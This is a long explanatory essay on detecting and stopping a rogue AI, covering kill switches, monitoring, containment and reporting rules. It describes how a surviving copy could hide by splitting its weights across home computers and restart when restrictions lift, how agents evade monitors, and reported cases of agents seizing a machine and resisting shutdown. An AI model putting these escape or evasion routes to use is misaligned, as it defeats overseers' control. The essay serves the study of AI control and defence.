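If AI keeps improving, defenders may not be able to outthink it. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a paper by Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the think tank RAND, suggests security that wouldn't require them to. It would be based on limits of computation, information and physics that would hold even for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

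Encryption provides the clearest examples of a defender's advantage. A common kind of key has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. This protection depends on there being no shortcut, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. A one-time pad does not depend on this. It combines a message with a random key of the same length that the sender and receiver use only once. Every possible message of that length then fits the encrypted text equally well, so even an intelligent attacker cannot work out which one was sent.

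Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, protecting a message from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, change to encryption that should resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad. The researchers expect each layer to force AIvan to spend more time and effort and to increase the chance that someone notices it, but they don't claim that the layers make the message perfectly safe.

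Gruetzemacher applies the same idea to machinery. He suggests that autonomous equipment should contain hardware that accepts only commands with a valid cryptographic authorisation, and that people should be able to shut down energy systems quickly by physical means. An attacker can't operate a manual switch over the internet.

The limits in these proposals protect only what they cover. A one-time pad keeps a message secret in transit, but the recipient may read it on a computer with an old security flaw or be persuaded to reveal it. Physical separation has also failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, probably carried on a USB stick, reached centrifuges whose control systems were not connected to the internet.

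Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is unreliable and may expose the AI that attempts it. They add that defenders can require several people to approve an important action. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three people, and they decided independently, it would have a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. But if they all relied on the same forged order from their director, the chance could be close to 10%. The protection is much stronger if each person has to check the order through a separate channel.

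Old infrastructure is a harder problem because it is widespread. Many power stations, hospitals and factories use equipment designed long before anyone considered such an attacker, and replacing it would take years. The proposal is most convincing for a few systems where failure would be catastrophic and some inconvenience is acceptable, such as nuclear weapons controls. It would do much less to protect ordinary companies that a rogue AI might steal money and processors from.

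## How could a rogue AI be stopped once it is found?

If a rogue AI runs in one place, cutting off its power or internet connection may be enough to stop it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that this "could be trivially easy" in a single building or data centre. If the system has copies in many places, shutting down one site won't stop it, and the measures that might reach every copy are harder to arrange and do more damage to everyone else.

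### From one run to a whole region

The speeds in this table are rough, and they count from the decision to act.

| Measure | Speed | Who can order it | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a run | Seconds to hours | The developer or operator | Whatever the agent has already sent or planted | Lost work |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes | Whoever issued them | Passwords and accounts nobody knows about | Interruptions for others who use them |
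| Lock the weights | Minutes to hours | The developer | Copies that have already left | The model's users lose it |
| Close cloud accounts | Minutes to hours | The cloud company | Accounts under other names or with other companies | Innocent customers cut off |
| Seize servers | Hours to months | Police, usually with a court order | Unknown servers and many foreign ones | Losses for others on the same machines |
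| Isolate a network | Minutes to hours | Its owner | Copies elsewhere | An organisation offline |
| Cut off a region | Under an hour to days | A government | Satellite links, and copies inside the region | Most online business stops |
| Shut down a region's power | Minutes to hours | Grid operators and governments | Sites with generators | Probably deaths |
| Shut down the internet | Unknown | Nobody alone | Private and satellite links | Worldwide disruption |

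Whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power, as the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*. But an action it has already started may continue. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that if the agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, the payment may still go through. Britain's NCSC therefore advises organisations to make sure they can restrict an agent's network access and cut its connection to the model, as well as end its processes.

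An agent may also be able to keep running after its model is cut off. The law professor Thinh Nguyen says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the program controlling an agent may be only 20 to 30 lines long, and that if one company cuts it off, it can send its requests to another company's model. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would certainly stop it. That seems too pessimistic for most cases, because the program needs an account with the new provider, the new model may refuse the task, and providers can warn one another. But responders who stop a model still need to find the program that was using it.

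Revoking credentials can cut off one AI system while everything else keeps running. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software company's executive, argues for this over a general off switch because a large organisation may run thousands of models and agents. Revocation works only on credentials that defenders know about. OpenAI revoked its agents' passwords on 5 July 2026, and agents were on the internet again by 8 July.

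Locking a model's weights means removing permission to read the file that stores them. This can prevent a theft but can't recall a stolen copy. The lock also has to cover the machines already running the model, because each group of them holds a full copy in memory. Businesses that rely on the model would suddenly lose access to it. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

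Police can seize servers, but finding them takes time. In January 2021, after about two years of work, police in eight countries took over hundreds of servers that controlled Emotet, a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. They then used the servers to remove the program from victims' machines. Emotet returned that November because most of the people behind it were still free. A rogue AI could rebuild in the same way if a copy of it stayed hidden.

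Governments have cut whole countries off from the internet. In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country's networks went offline within about half an hour. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for several days, and some people got around the shutdown by dialling foreign providers by phone. The shutdown lasted five days, and the OECD estimated that it cost at least $90 million. Such a shutdown would separate an AI running inside the country from the rest of the world, but the AI could keep running there.

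Shutting down a region's power would be a poor way to stop a rogue AI. *What is a kill switch* (The Indian Express, 2026) notes that data centres have backup systems for outages. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, trains and phone networks failed while large data centres kept running on generators. Shutting off one data centre and its generators would do far less harm, but responders would need to know which one to disconnect.

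*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) says that responders need to know where an incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the model's provider can answer these questions quickly. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, finding its origin could take days, and until then responders can only use a broad measure or wait.

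### What companies were building in autumn 2026

By September 2026, most AI companies had ways to switch off their own systems, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, cited in The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). Incidents that summer led several of them to build faster and more reliable shutdown methods.

OpenAI announced the most detailed design on 9 November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any model in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still authorised. Once a person or a monitoring system has ended the job, its number is no longer authorised. Stopping a model can take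 up to 35 seconds because the software reuses the results of recent checks to reduce traffic. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects all requests.

This design doesn't rely on the agent or the researcher's code to obey an order to stop. The job's other programs may keep running, but they get nothing more from the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests, and no figures on how often the kill switch has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. An agent that took control of the machines running the model might be able to remove the check, and in July agents took full control of one of OpenAI's underlying machines.

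The 35 seconds also cover only the last part of the response. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up worrying activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the whole process should take about an hour. If staff had followed this rule after the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, they would have stopped the agents by about 12:34, five hours earlier than they did and before the agents took over that machine. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when staff traced the alarm to a hacking test and could have called it false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

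A fast kill switch doesn't help if nobody detects the rogue behaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Half of the attacks were never detected, and only eight were detected in all ten runs.

Other companies sell kill switches to businesses that use agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft has one that can halt a single request, an agent or a company's entire account, and blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. On 28 September, Nvidia launched Sentry, which monitors and quarantines agents at the hardware level, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* says that Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike have also built kill switches.

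When businesses have AI agents supervise one another, an agent may interfere with another's shutdown. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes an experiment on 17 models in which agents did this in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The experiment took place in an artificial setting and doesn't show that agents would resist a real shutdown, but it is a good reason not to give them control of the off switch.

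NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* notes that these mechanisms may not reach open models or systems on outside hardware. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, would cover these cases by building AI chips that stop working without a valid licence, so a rogue AI on stolen processors would eventually lose the use of them. But the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to require the feature, and people would have to replace the chips already in use.

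### Three options with global reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It considers a high-altitude nuclear explosion, an internet shutdown and specialised AI, and finds none of them dependable.

A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce the voltage in the antenna to about 50 volts, and large computing facilities may offer this sort of protection. The strongest part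 of the pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

Nobody could know how well this would work without trying it. The pulses could wreck the power grids people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. If defenders knew which data centres to hit, they would do better to cut the power to those centres.

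Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
- **Names.** Computers look up a website's numerical address in a directory, and 12 organisations run the servers at the top of it. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the easiest option to arrange. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
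- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. More than 1,000 exchange points exist, however, along with private cables and satellites, so some traffic would continue.

None of these measures would remove the AI from the machines it was on, and people would have to find it without the internet. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected the company's data centres and disabled the tools that staff needed to repair them. The outage lasted about six hours.

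Vermeer's third option is to use other AI against the rogue. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the processors the rogue needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue's copies. He considers this approach relatively more promising, partly because defenders could give their AI whole data centres, while the rogue would have to steal its computing power. But the defenders' AI might lose if it were tightly restricted, and giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too.

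A crude version of the idea already exists. In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia's traffic then disrupted Air Canada's check-in and a US Navy network. Its author seems to have meant well but couldn't control the side effects.

Vermeer's conclusion applies only to what one country could do at short notice. He expects better options if countries plan together beforehand, since each could then shut down its own data centres or networks at an agreed signal. His results are therefore a strong reason not to rely on the United States acting alone at the last minute, but a weaker reason to doubt a prepared international response.

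### Circuit-breakers, escalation and the reset problem

A rogue AI operating worldwide would depend on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, and containment means cutting it off from them. Gruetzemacher divides containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures include shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 measures shut down power and production, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical supplies. He considers a class of measures justified once the incident threatens to do roughly as much damage as the measures would.

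How to stop a rogue AI also depends on the kind of incident. In an accident, such as automated agents bidding against each other until they exhaust a shared resource, the harm stops when someone disconnects them. Gruetzemacher's automatic circuit-breakers suit these cases because they act quickly and are easy to reset. If a breaker itself fails, it should leave the systems disconnected, as Control Room does.

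An adversary could learn a fixed threshold and stay just below it, or trip the breaker on purpose to cause disruption. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to authorise each escalation against an adversary and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. He acknowledges that responders need to distinguish adversarial incidents from others but leaves the method to later work.

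Gruetzemacher also wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, though he concedes that it may not come quickly. Waiting for certainty can be expensive. Suppose a smaller shutdown would cost $1 billion and an unchecked incident $20 billion. If the shutdown always works, ordering it makes sense once the chance of a real threat exceeds 5%, or 10% if it works only half the time. He is more cautious about Class 2 measures because they would do so much more harm that a mistaken one would itself be a catastrophe. Stockpiles of food and medicine would make a shutdown less harmful, and he argues that leaders would then be more willing to order one in time.

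Gruetzemacher's warning against lifting containment too early applies even when defenders have removed nearly every copy. If they delete 999 of 1,000 copies and the number doubles every week once they reconnect the network, there will be about 1,000 again after ten weeks.

Finding every copy of a rogue AI is much harder when there are many. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one, and the chances are independent, they have about a 10% chance of missing at least one of ten copies. With 1,000 copies, they will almost certainly miss at least one. To have a 90% chance of finding all 1,000, they would need about a 99.99% chance of finding each one.

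A rogue AI could also prepare for the search. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when governments seem to be lifting restrictions. He suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while defenders check them. Replacing all network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts anyone would do it unless the damage had already been close to existential.

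### Could one surviving copy recover?

Players had to stop a rogue AI in a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about very rapid AI progress. The AI went rogue openly, and the players responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging the servers. By one participant's account, this took a few months, and by then an extremely capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably find a way to rebuild its power. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have been able to compete with it.

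The exercise shows how a slow shutdown can fail, but it isn't evidence that a hidden copy would win. The players decided that outcome by their own judgement and assumed the survivor was a superintelligence. The argument looks different for a copy of a model closer to today's, with no money or hardware of its own.

To run on home computers, a rogue copy of a one-terabyte model would have to be split across 125 of them, with 8 gigabytes on each. Each new token would have to pass through all of them in turn, so at 0.05 seconds per step, a token would take 6.25 seconds. The model would produce about 14,000 tokens a day and need about a year to match the 5 million that a very active agent produces in a day. It could work on several tasks in parallel, but each would still be slow. If each computer were online 90% of the time, all 125 would almost never be online together. With each piece stored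 on three computers, the whole model would be available about 88% of the time, but the AI would have to keep 375 machines hidden.

A small model avoids most of this trouble because it fits on one gaming computer. But it would be much less capable, and its electricity use and the computer's slowness might make the owner suspicious.

Pessimists can answer that the copy needs this arrangement only until it finds something better. It could steal money, break into a server with suitable processors or persuade a person to help. A criminal group or a government might welcome a capable AI and pay for its hardware. The copy could wait years for such an opportunity, while defenders would be under pressure to lift restrictions that were costing them money every day.

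Optimists reply that each of these steps could expose it. After a first emergency, people would also know what to look for. If defenders then removed copies quickly enough that each started only 0.5 others on average, a single survivor would lead to an average of two copies in total, including itself, before the line died out. If each started 1.5 others, the population could grow again, although a simple model with random successes still gives it about a 42% chance of dying out first. An AI that planned carefully might do better than the random model.

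*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if infrastructure were secure enough to withstand even a superintelligence, it would matter much less whether a copy of a rogue AI survived or whether powerful models were freely available. But few systems are that secure now.

For a system near today's level, the optimists have the stronger argument if the copy has no money, hardware or human ally. Having any one of these would change the outcome considerably, and defenders may not be able to tell whether it does. The outcome is much less certain for a superintelligence, which might find a way to run on fewer resources or a source of help that nobody had considered. Defenders would then want capable AI systems of their own, so unplugging every server, as the players did, could leave them worse off if they missed a copy.

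## How quickly could companies and governments decide to act?

Deciding to act on an alarm can take longer than raising it. In West Africa's Ebola epidemic, about 111 days passed between the first patient's illness and the announcement of the outbreak, and the WHO took another 138 days to declare an emergency.

People facing a rogue AI would have to believe the alarm, work out what caused it, find someone with the authority to act and accept the downsides of acting. If the system had spread abroad, they would also have to persuade other countries to act.

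### From alarm to order

Before the US stock markets opened on 1 August 2012, computers at the trading firm Knight Capital sent employees 97 emails about a software error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the software placed unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. While trying to stop the orders, staff removed new code from the servers where it was working properly, which increased the losses. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff also had an accurate warning but let their agents' test continue.

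An order to stop a model can also be delayed if nobody knows which developer to send it to. Hugging Face cut off an intruder a week before OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own model.

Delegating authority beforehand can save a lot of time. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Control room staff already had permission to stop the pipeline if they thought it was unsafe, and by 6:10 a.m. they had shut down all 5,500 miles of it. But the pipeline stayed closed for five days and thousands of petrol stations ran dry, although investigators found no sign that the criminals had got beyond the company's business computers.

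Governments often have less clear authority. A 1934 US law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but lawyers disagree about how far it covers the internet, and a rogue AI might not count as a war. Leaders may also hesitate because they fear political and economic harm. The Associated Press reported in 2015 on internal documents about Ebola in which WHO officials worried that declaring an emergency would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

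If each of the five steps takes a day and people take them one after another, a system that doubles daily grows 32-fold before anyone gives the order. It would only double if people could take all five steps at once. Some steps have to wait for others, since nobody can weigh what an order would sacrifice without knowing roughly what the order would be. But a company or government can decide who has authority, and what it would be willing to sacrifice, long before an alarm.

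### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has used role-play to explore how senior US officials might handle such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with different participants. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and asked them to agree on a recommendation.

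The scenario began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and the government did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

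The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action in places like the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, and a rogue AI could exploit this by planting evidence that pointed to China.

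Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, so a government could start on them before it had identified the attacker. Participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In all four sessions, participants wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or how to reach their manufacturers, many of which might be abroad. Many participants pointed out that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one session, participants realised that the AI might already have compromised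 the phone and internet connections they would need to coordinate a response.

They also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The dispute over attribution came up in every session, so the exercise is better evidence of what would divide real officials than of how long they would take to decide. Only seven of the 50 participants were current or former principals, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The organisers also supplied the attribution after an imaginary week, so nobody had to work it out. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, but the scenario had already put the agents all over the world.

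### What emergency plans recommend

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) plan for an earlier stage. In their scenario, an AI is speeding up its developer's research about tenfold, and the company's safety staff fear that the system will soon be able to break out. They propose that, within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the US government halt the system's development, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. Later steps might include nationalising the most dangerous research and seeking a treaty with China.

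Most of the ten recommendations from Wasil and colleagues concern what has to be in place before an emergency. Worried employees in the scenario don't know whom to contact, so the paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. It also recommends regular interviews with developers' employees, government auditors inside the companies, a dedicated emergency unit, and drills. Agencies would agree in advance on their responsibilities and on which events should activate a plan. The 48 hours would start only once the government had detected the danger. Halting a private company's research that quickly would require legal powers established beforehand.

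It is difficult to decide which events should activate an emergency plan. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks also differed in how they handled escalation. The paper recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments protect employees who speak up and consider making incident reports mandatory.

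*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the scheme's scope. The assessor then escalates immediately, even if nobody has been hurt, if the AI helped with weapons of mass destruction, its model weights were stolen, or its developer lost control of it. Otherwise, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same cause and judges them together. The remaining criteria cover the type and severity of the harm, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss. The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard".

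Gomez and colleagues applied the scheme to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". Judging incidents as a group made a difference for sexual deepfakes, where each image did limited harm but one AI tool was producing about 6,700 an hour at its peak. The same approach would suit the AI break-ins of 2026, most of which did little damage individually.

The one case chosen to represent loss of control, an autonomous agent pursuing the wrong goals, was classified only as an alert. That may be right for a minor incident, but it shows that an assessor still has to decide whether an agent's misbehaviour amounts to a loss of control. Gomez and colleagues also designed the criteria, picked the incidents and judged the results, so people with less time and information might apply the scheme less consistently.

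Thresholds are easier to apply when staff can measure them. Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's rules for financial firms as a model. Under those rules, the criteria for a serious computer failure include affecting more than 10% of users or lasting more than 24 hours. A similar rule for AI might cover an agent that creates an administrator account or reaches the internet from a sealed test.

Chatham House, a British think tank, wants emergency powers to take effect automatically when an incident meets conditions set in advance. A government could then demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions, subject to court review. It also recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis. For example, an American-led proposal to phase down HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016.

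### China's plans and the channel to Washington

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a government standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide incident management into four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

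The guidelines aren't binding. Zhang and colleagues think China's current AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to specific safety measures they will take if a model proves dangerous.

An established chain of command could help China act quickly once its leaders believed an alarm, but officials may suppress early warnings. China already had a four-phase emergency law when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, yet police there reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about the disease.

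In all four Robot Insurgency sessions, participants wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI in place before a crisis began. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

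A direct line between governments can save hours, but only if the other side answers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline the next year. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. The announcement of an AI channel doesn't show that either government would answer, or that it would admit the rogue system was its own.

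### How soon companies must report

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents". California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The last column of the table shows how many copies there would be by the reporting deadline if a single copy doubled daily from the start of the reporting period.

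| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | When the clock starts | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers it | 32,768 |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers it | 2 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer confirms it or has good reason to believe it | 8 |
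| New York, RAISE Act | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers it | 2 |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer learns that its model was involved | 4 |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The developer learns that its model was involved | 32 |
| EU Code | Other serious harm | Up to 15 days | The developer learns that its model was involved | Up to 32,768 |

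The difference between the two states' deadlines could have mattered in the summer of 2026. If both laws had applied and OpenAI's clock had started with the alert of 27 June, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. David Kennedy said an attack on his client lasted 14 minutes, and even the shortest deadline is far too long for an attack that fast.

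But OpenAI might not have had to report the incident to either state. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only trigger that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, excluding tests designed to provoke such deception. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. The agents killed nobody, and OpenAI says it saw little evidence that they tried to deceive its staff.

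A company can stop a model without waiting for a reporting deadline, and early reports can help governments recognise a pattern. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing in the EU, which may also make companies more willing to report. But the reporting sections of the two state laws don't authorise the offices that receive the reports to order a shutdown. Those offices can share reports with other parts of government, but outside government they release only anonymised annual summaries. That could leave other developers uninformed, whereas OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for its own break-ins.

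### Should machines make the decision?

An automatic shutdown would remove most of the decision delay, but it would also act on every false alarm. If rogue systems are rare, nearly all alarms could be false, and a hospital or power company that relied on the model would lose it each time. Someone could also trigger a shutdown deliberately to harm a competitor or a country. Participants in two of the Robot Insurgency sessions raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into large numbers of products.

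People sometimes catch errors that an automatic system would act on. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. An automatic counterattack could have started a nuclear war, but pausing an AI service by mistake would be much easier to undo.

Stock markets use brief automatic pauses for this reason. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. These circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened after 15 minutes each time.

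A badly designed circuit breaker can worsen the problem it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused stock trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Traders rushed to sell before the second limit, and on the fourth day the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators abandoned the breaker that evening. A rogue AI that knew what would trigger a breaker could likewise rush to finish before it took effect.

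Nuclear power plants reduce false alarms by using several sensors for each sign of danger. Many reactors shut down automatically only when at least two sensors agree. If each of three sensors raises a false alarm 1% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will do so together about 0.03% of the time. If each sensor also misses a real danger 1% of the time, the chance of missing it falls by the same amount. AI monitors are less likely to make independent errors, and a rogue AI, unlike a reactor, may try to deceive them.

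Human judgement isn't always safer than an automatic response. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically after a valve stuck open. Operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water and cut the flow. About half of the reactor's core melted.

The case for automation depends heavily on how much a false alarm costs. Suppose a company's monitor raises one false alarm a week, and each pauses a service for an hour at a cost of $100,000, or $5.2 million a year in total. If waiting for a person to decide would let a real incident do an extra $500 million in damage, the automatic pause is worthwhile as long as such incidents happen more than about once a century. If each false alarm stopped the service for a whole day at the same hourly cost, real incidents would have to happen more than once every four years for the pause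 to be worthwhile.

These numbers support automatic pauses for a single test or agent, which its owner can restart within minutes, but not an automatic shutdown of a region's internet or electricity. A single false alarm there could kill people before anyone could restore service.

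## Would a dangerous AI give warning before it could not be stopped?

People would probably decide more quickly how to respond to a dangerous AI if they had already seen a weaker system go wrong. A warning shot is a failure serious enough to alert people and small enough to recover from. Optimists expect several warning shots before any AI system becomes too capable to stop, but pessimists think the most dangerous system would behave well until people could no longer stop it.

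### Why there might be a warning

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that we should expect warnings. They say organisations trust a machine with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a system with a serious fault would fail early and do little damage. In their example, a robot is told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately switch it off and redesign it.

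Narayanan and Kapoor think careless companies have lost out in the market before. Cruise, a self-driving car company, was less cautious than its rival Waymo, and fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. But they concede that a crash is easy to trace to a car. The harms of social media are much harder to trace to the software that chooses what people see, and regulators have been slow to act on them.

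A system might also pretend to be harmless until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem. Developers already test for deception and can examine a model's internal workings, and although better AI helps models deceive, it also helps developers catch them. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also expects people to lose control in steps. In its *Q&A* (2026), an IST researcher says the jump from Level 3 to Level 4 on the institute's warning scale comes when people may no longer be able to reverse what is happening.

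The argument makes four assumptions:

- Abilities grow gradually enough that a system that tries and fails comes before one that succeeds.
- A system with dangerous goals acts on them while it is still weak.
- People notice the failure and understand what caused it.
- They respond in time, and their response still works on more capable systems.

Whether people would get a warning depends mostly on whether the system misbehaves while it is still weak. If it did nothing wrong until it was strong, they would get no warning, even with smooth AI progress and excellent monitoring.

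### Why there might not be one

A dangerous AI might give no warning until it was too strong to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. A weak AI with goals its developers disliked could expect them to retrain it or shut it down if they found out, so its best plan would be to cooperate and behave like an AI that shared their goals. Its behavior would differ only once it was strong enough to win a conflict.

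Good behaviour would therefore be very weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals, and safe models pass a safety test 99% of the time. If dangerous models passed only half the time, a pass would lower the chance that the new model is dangerous to about 5%. But if dangerous models passed as often as safe ones, the chance would stay at 10% however many tests the new model passed.

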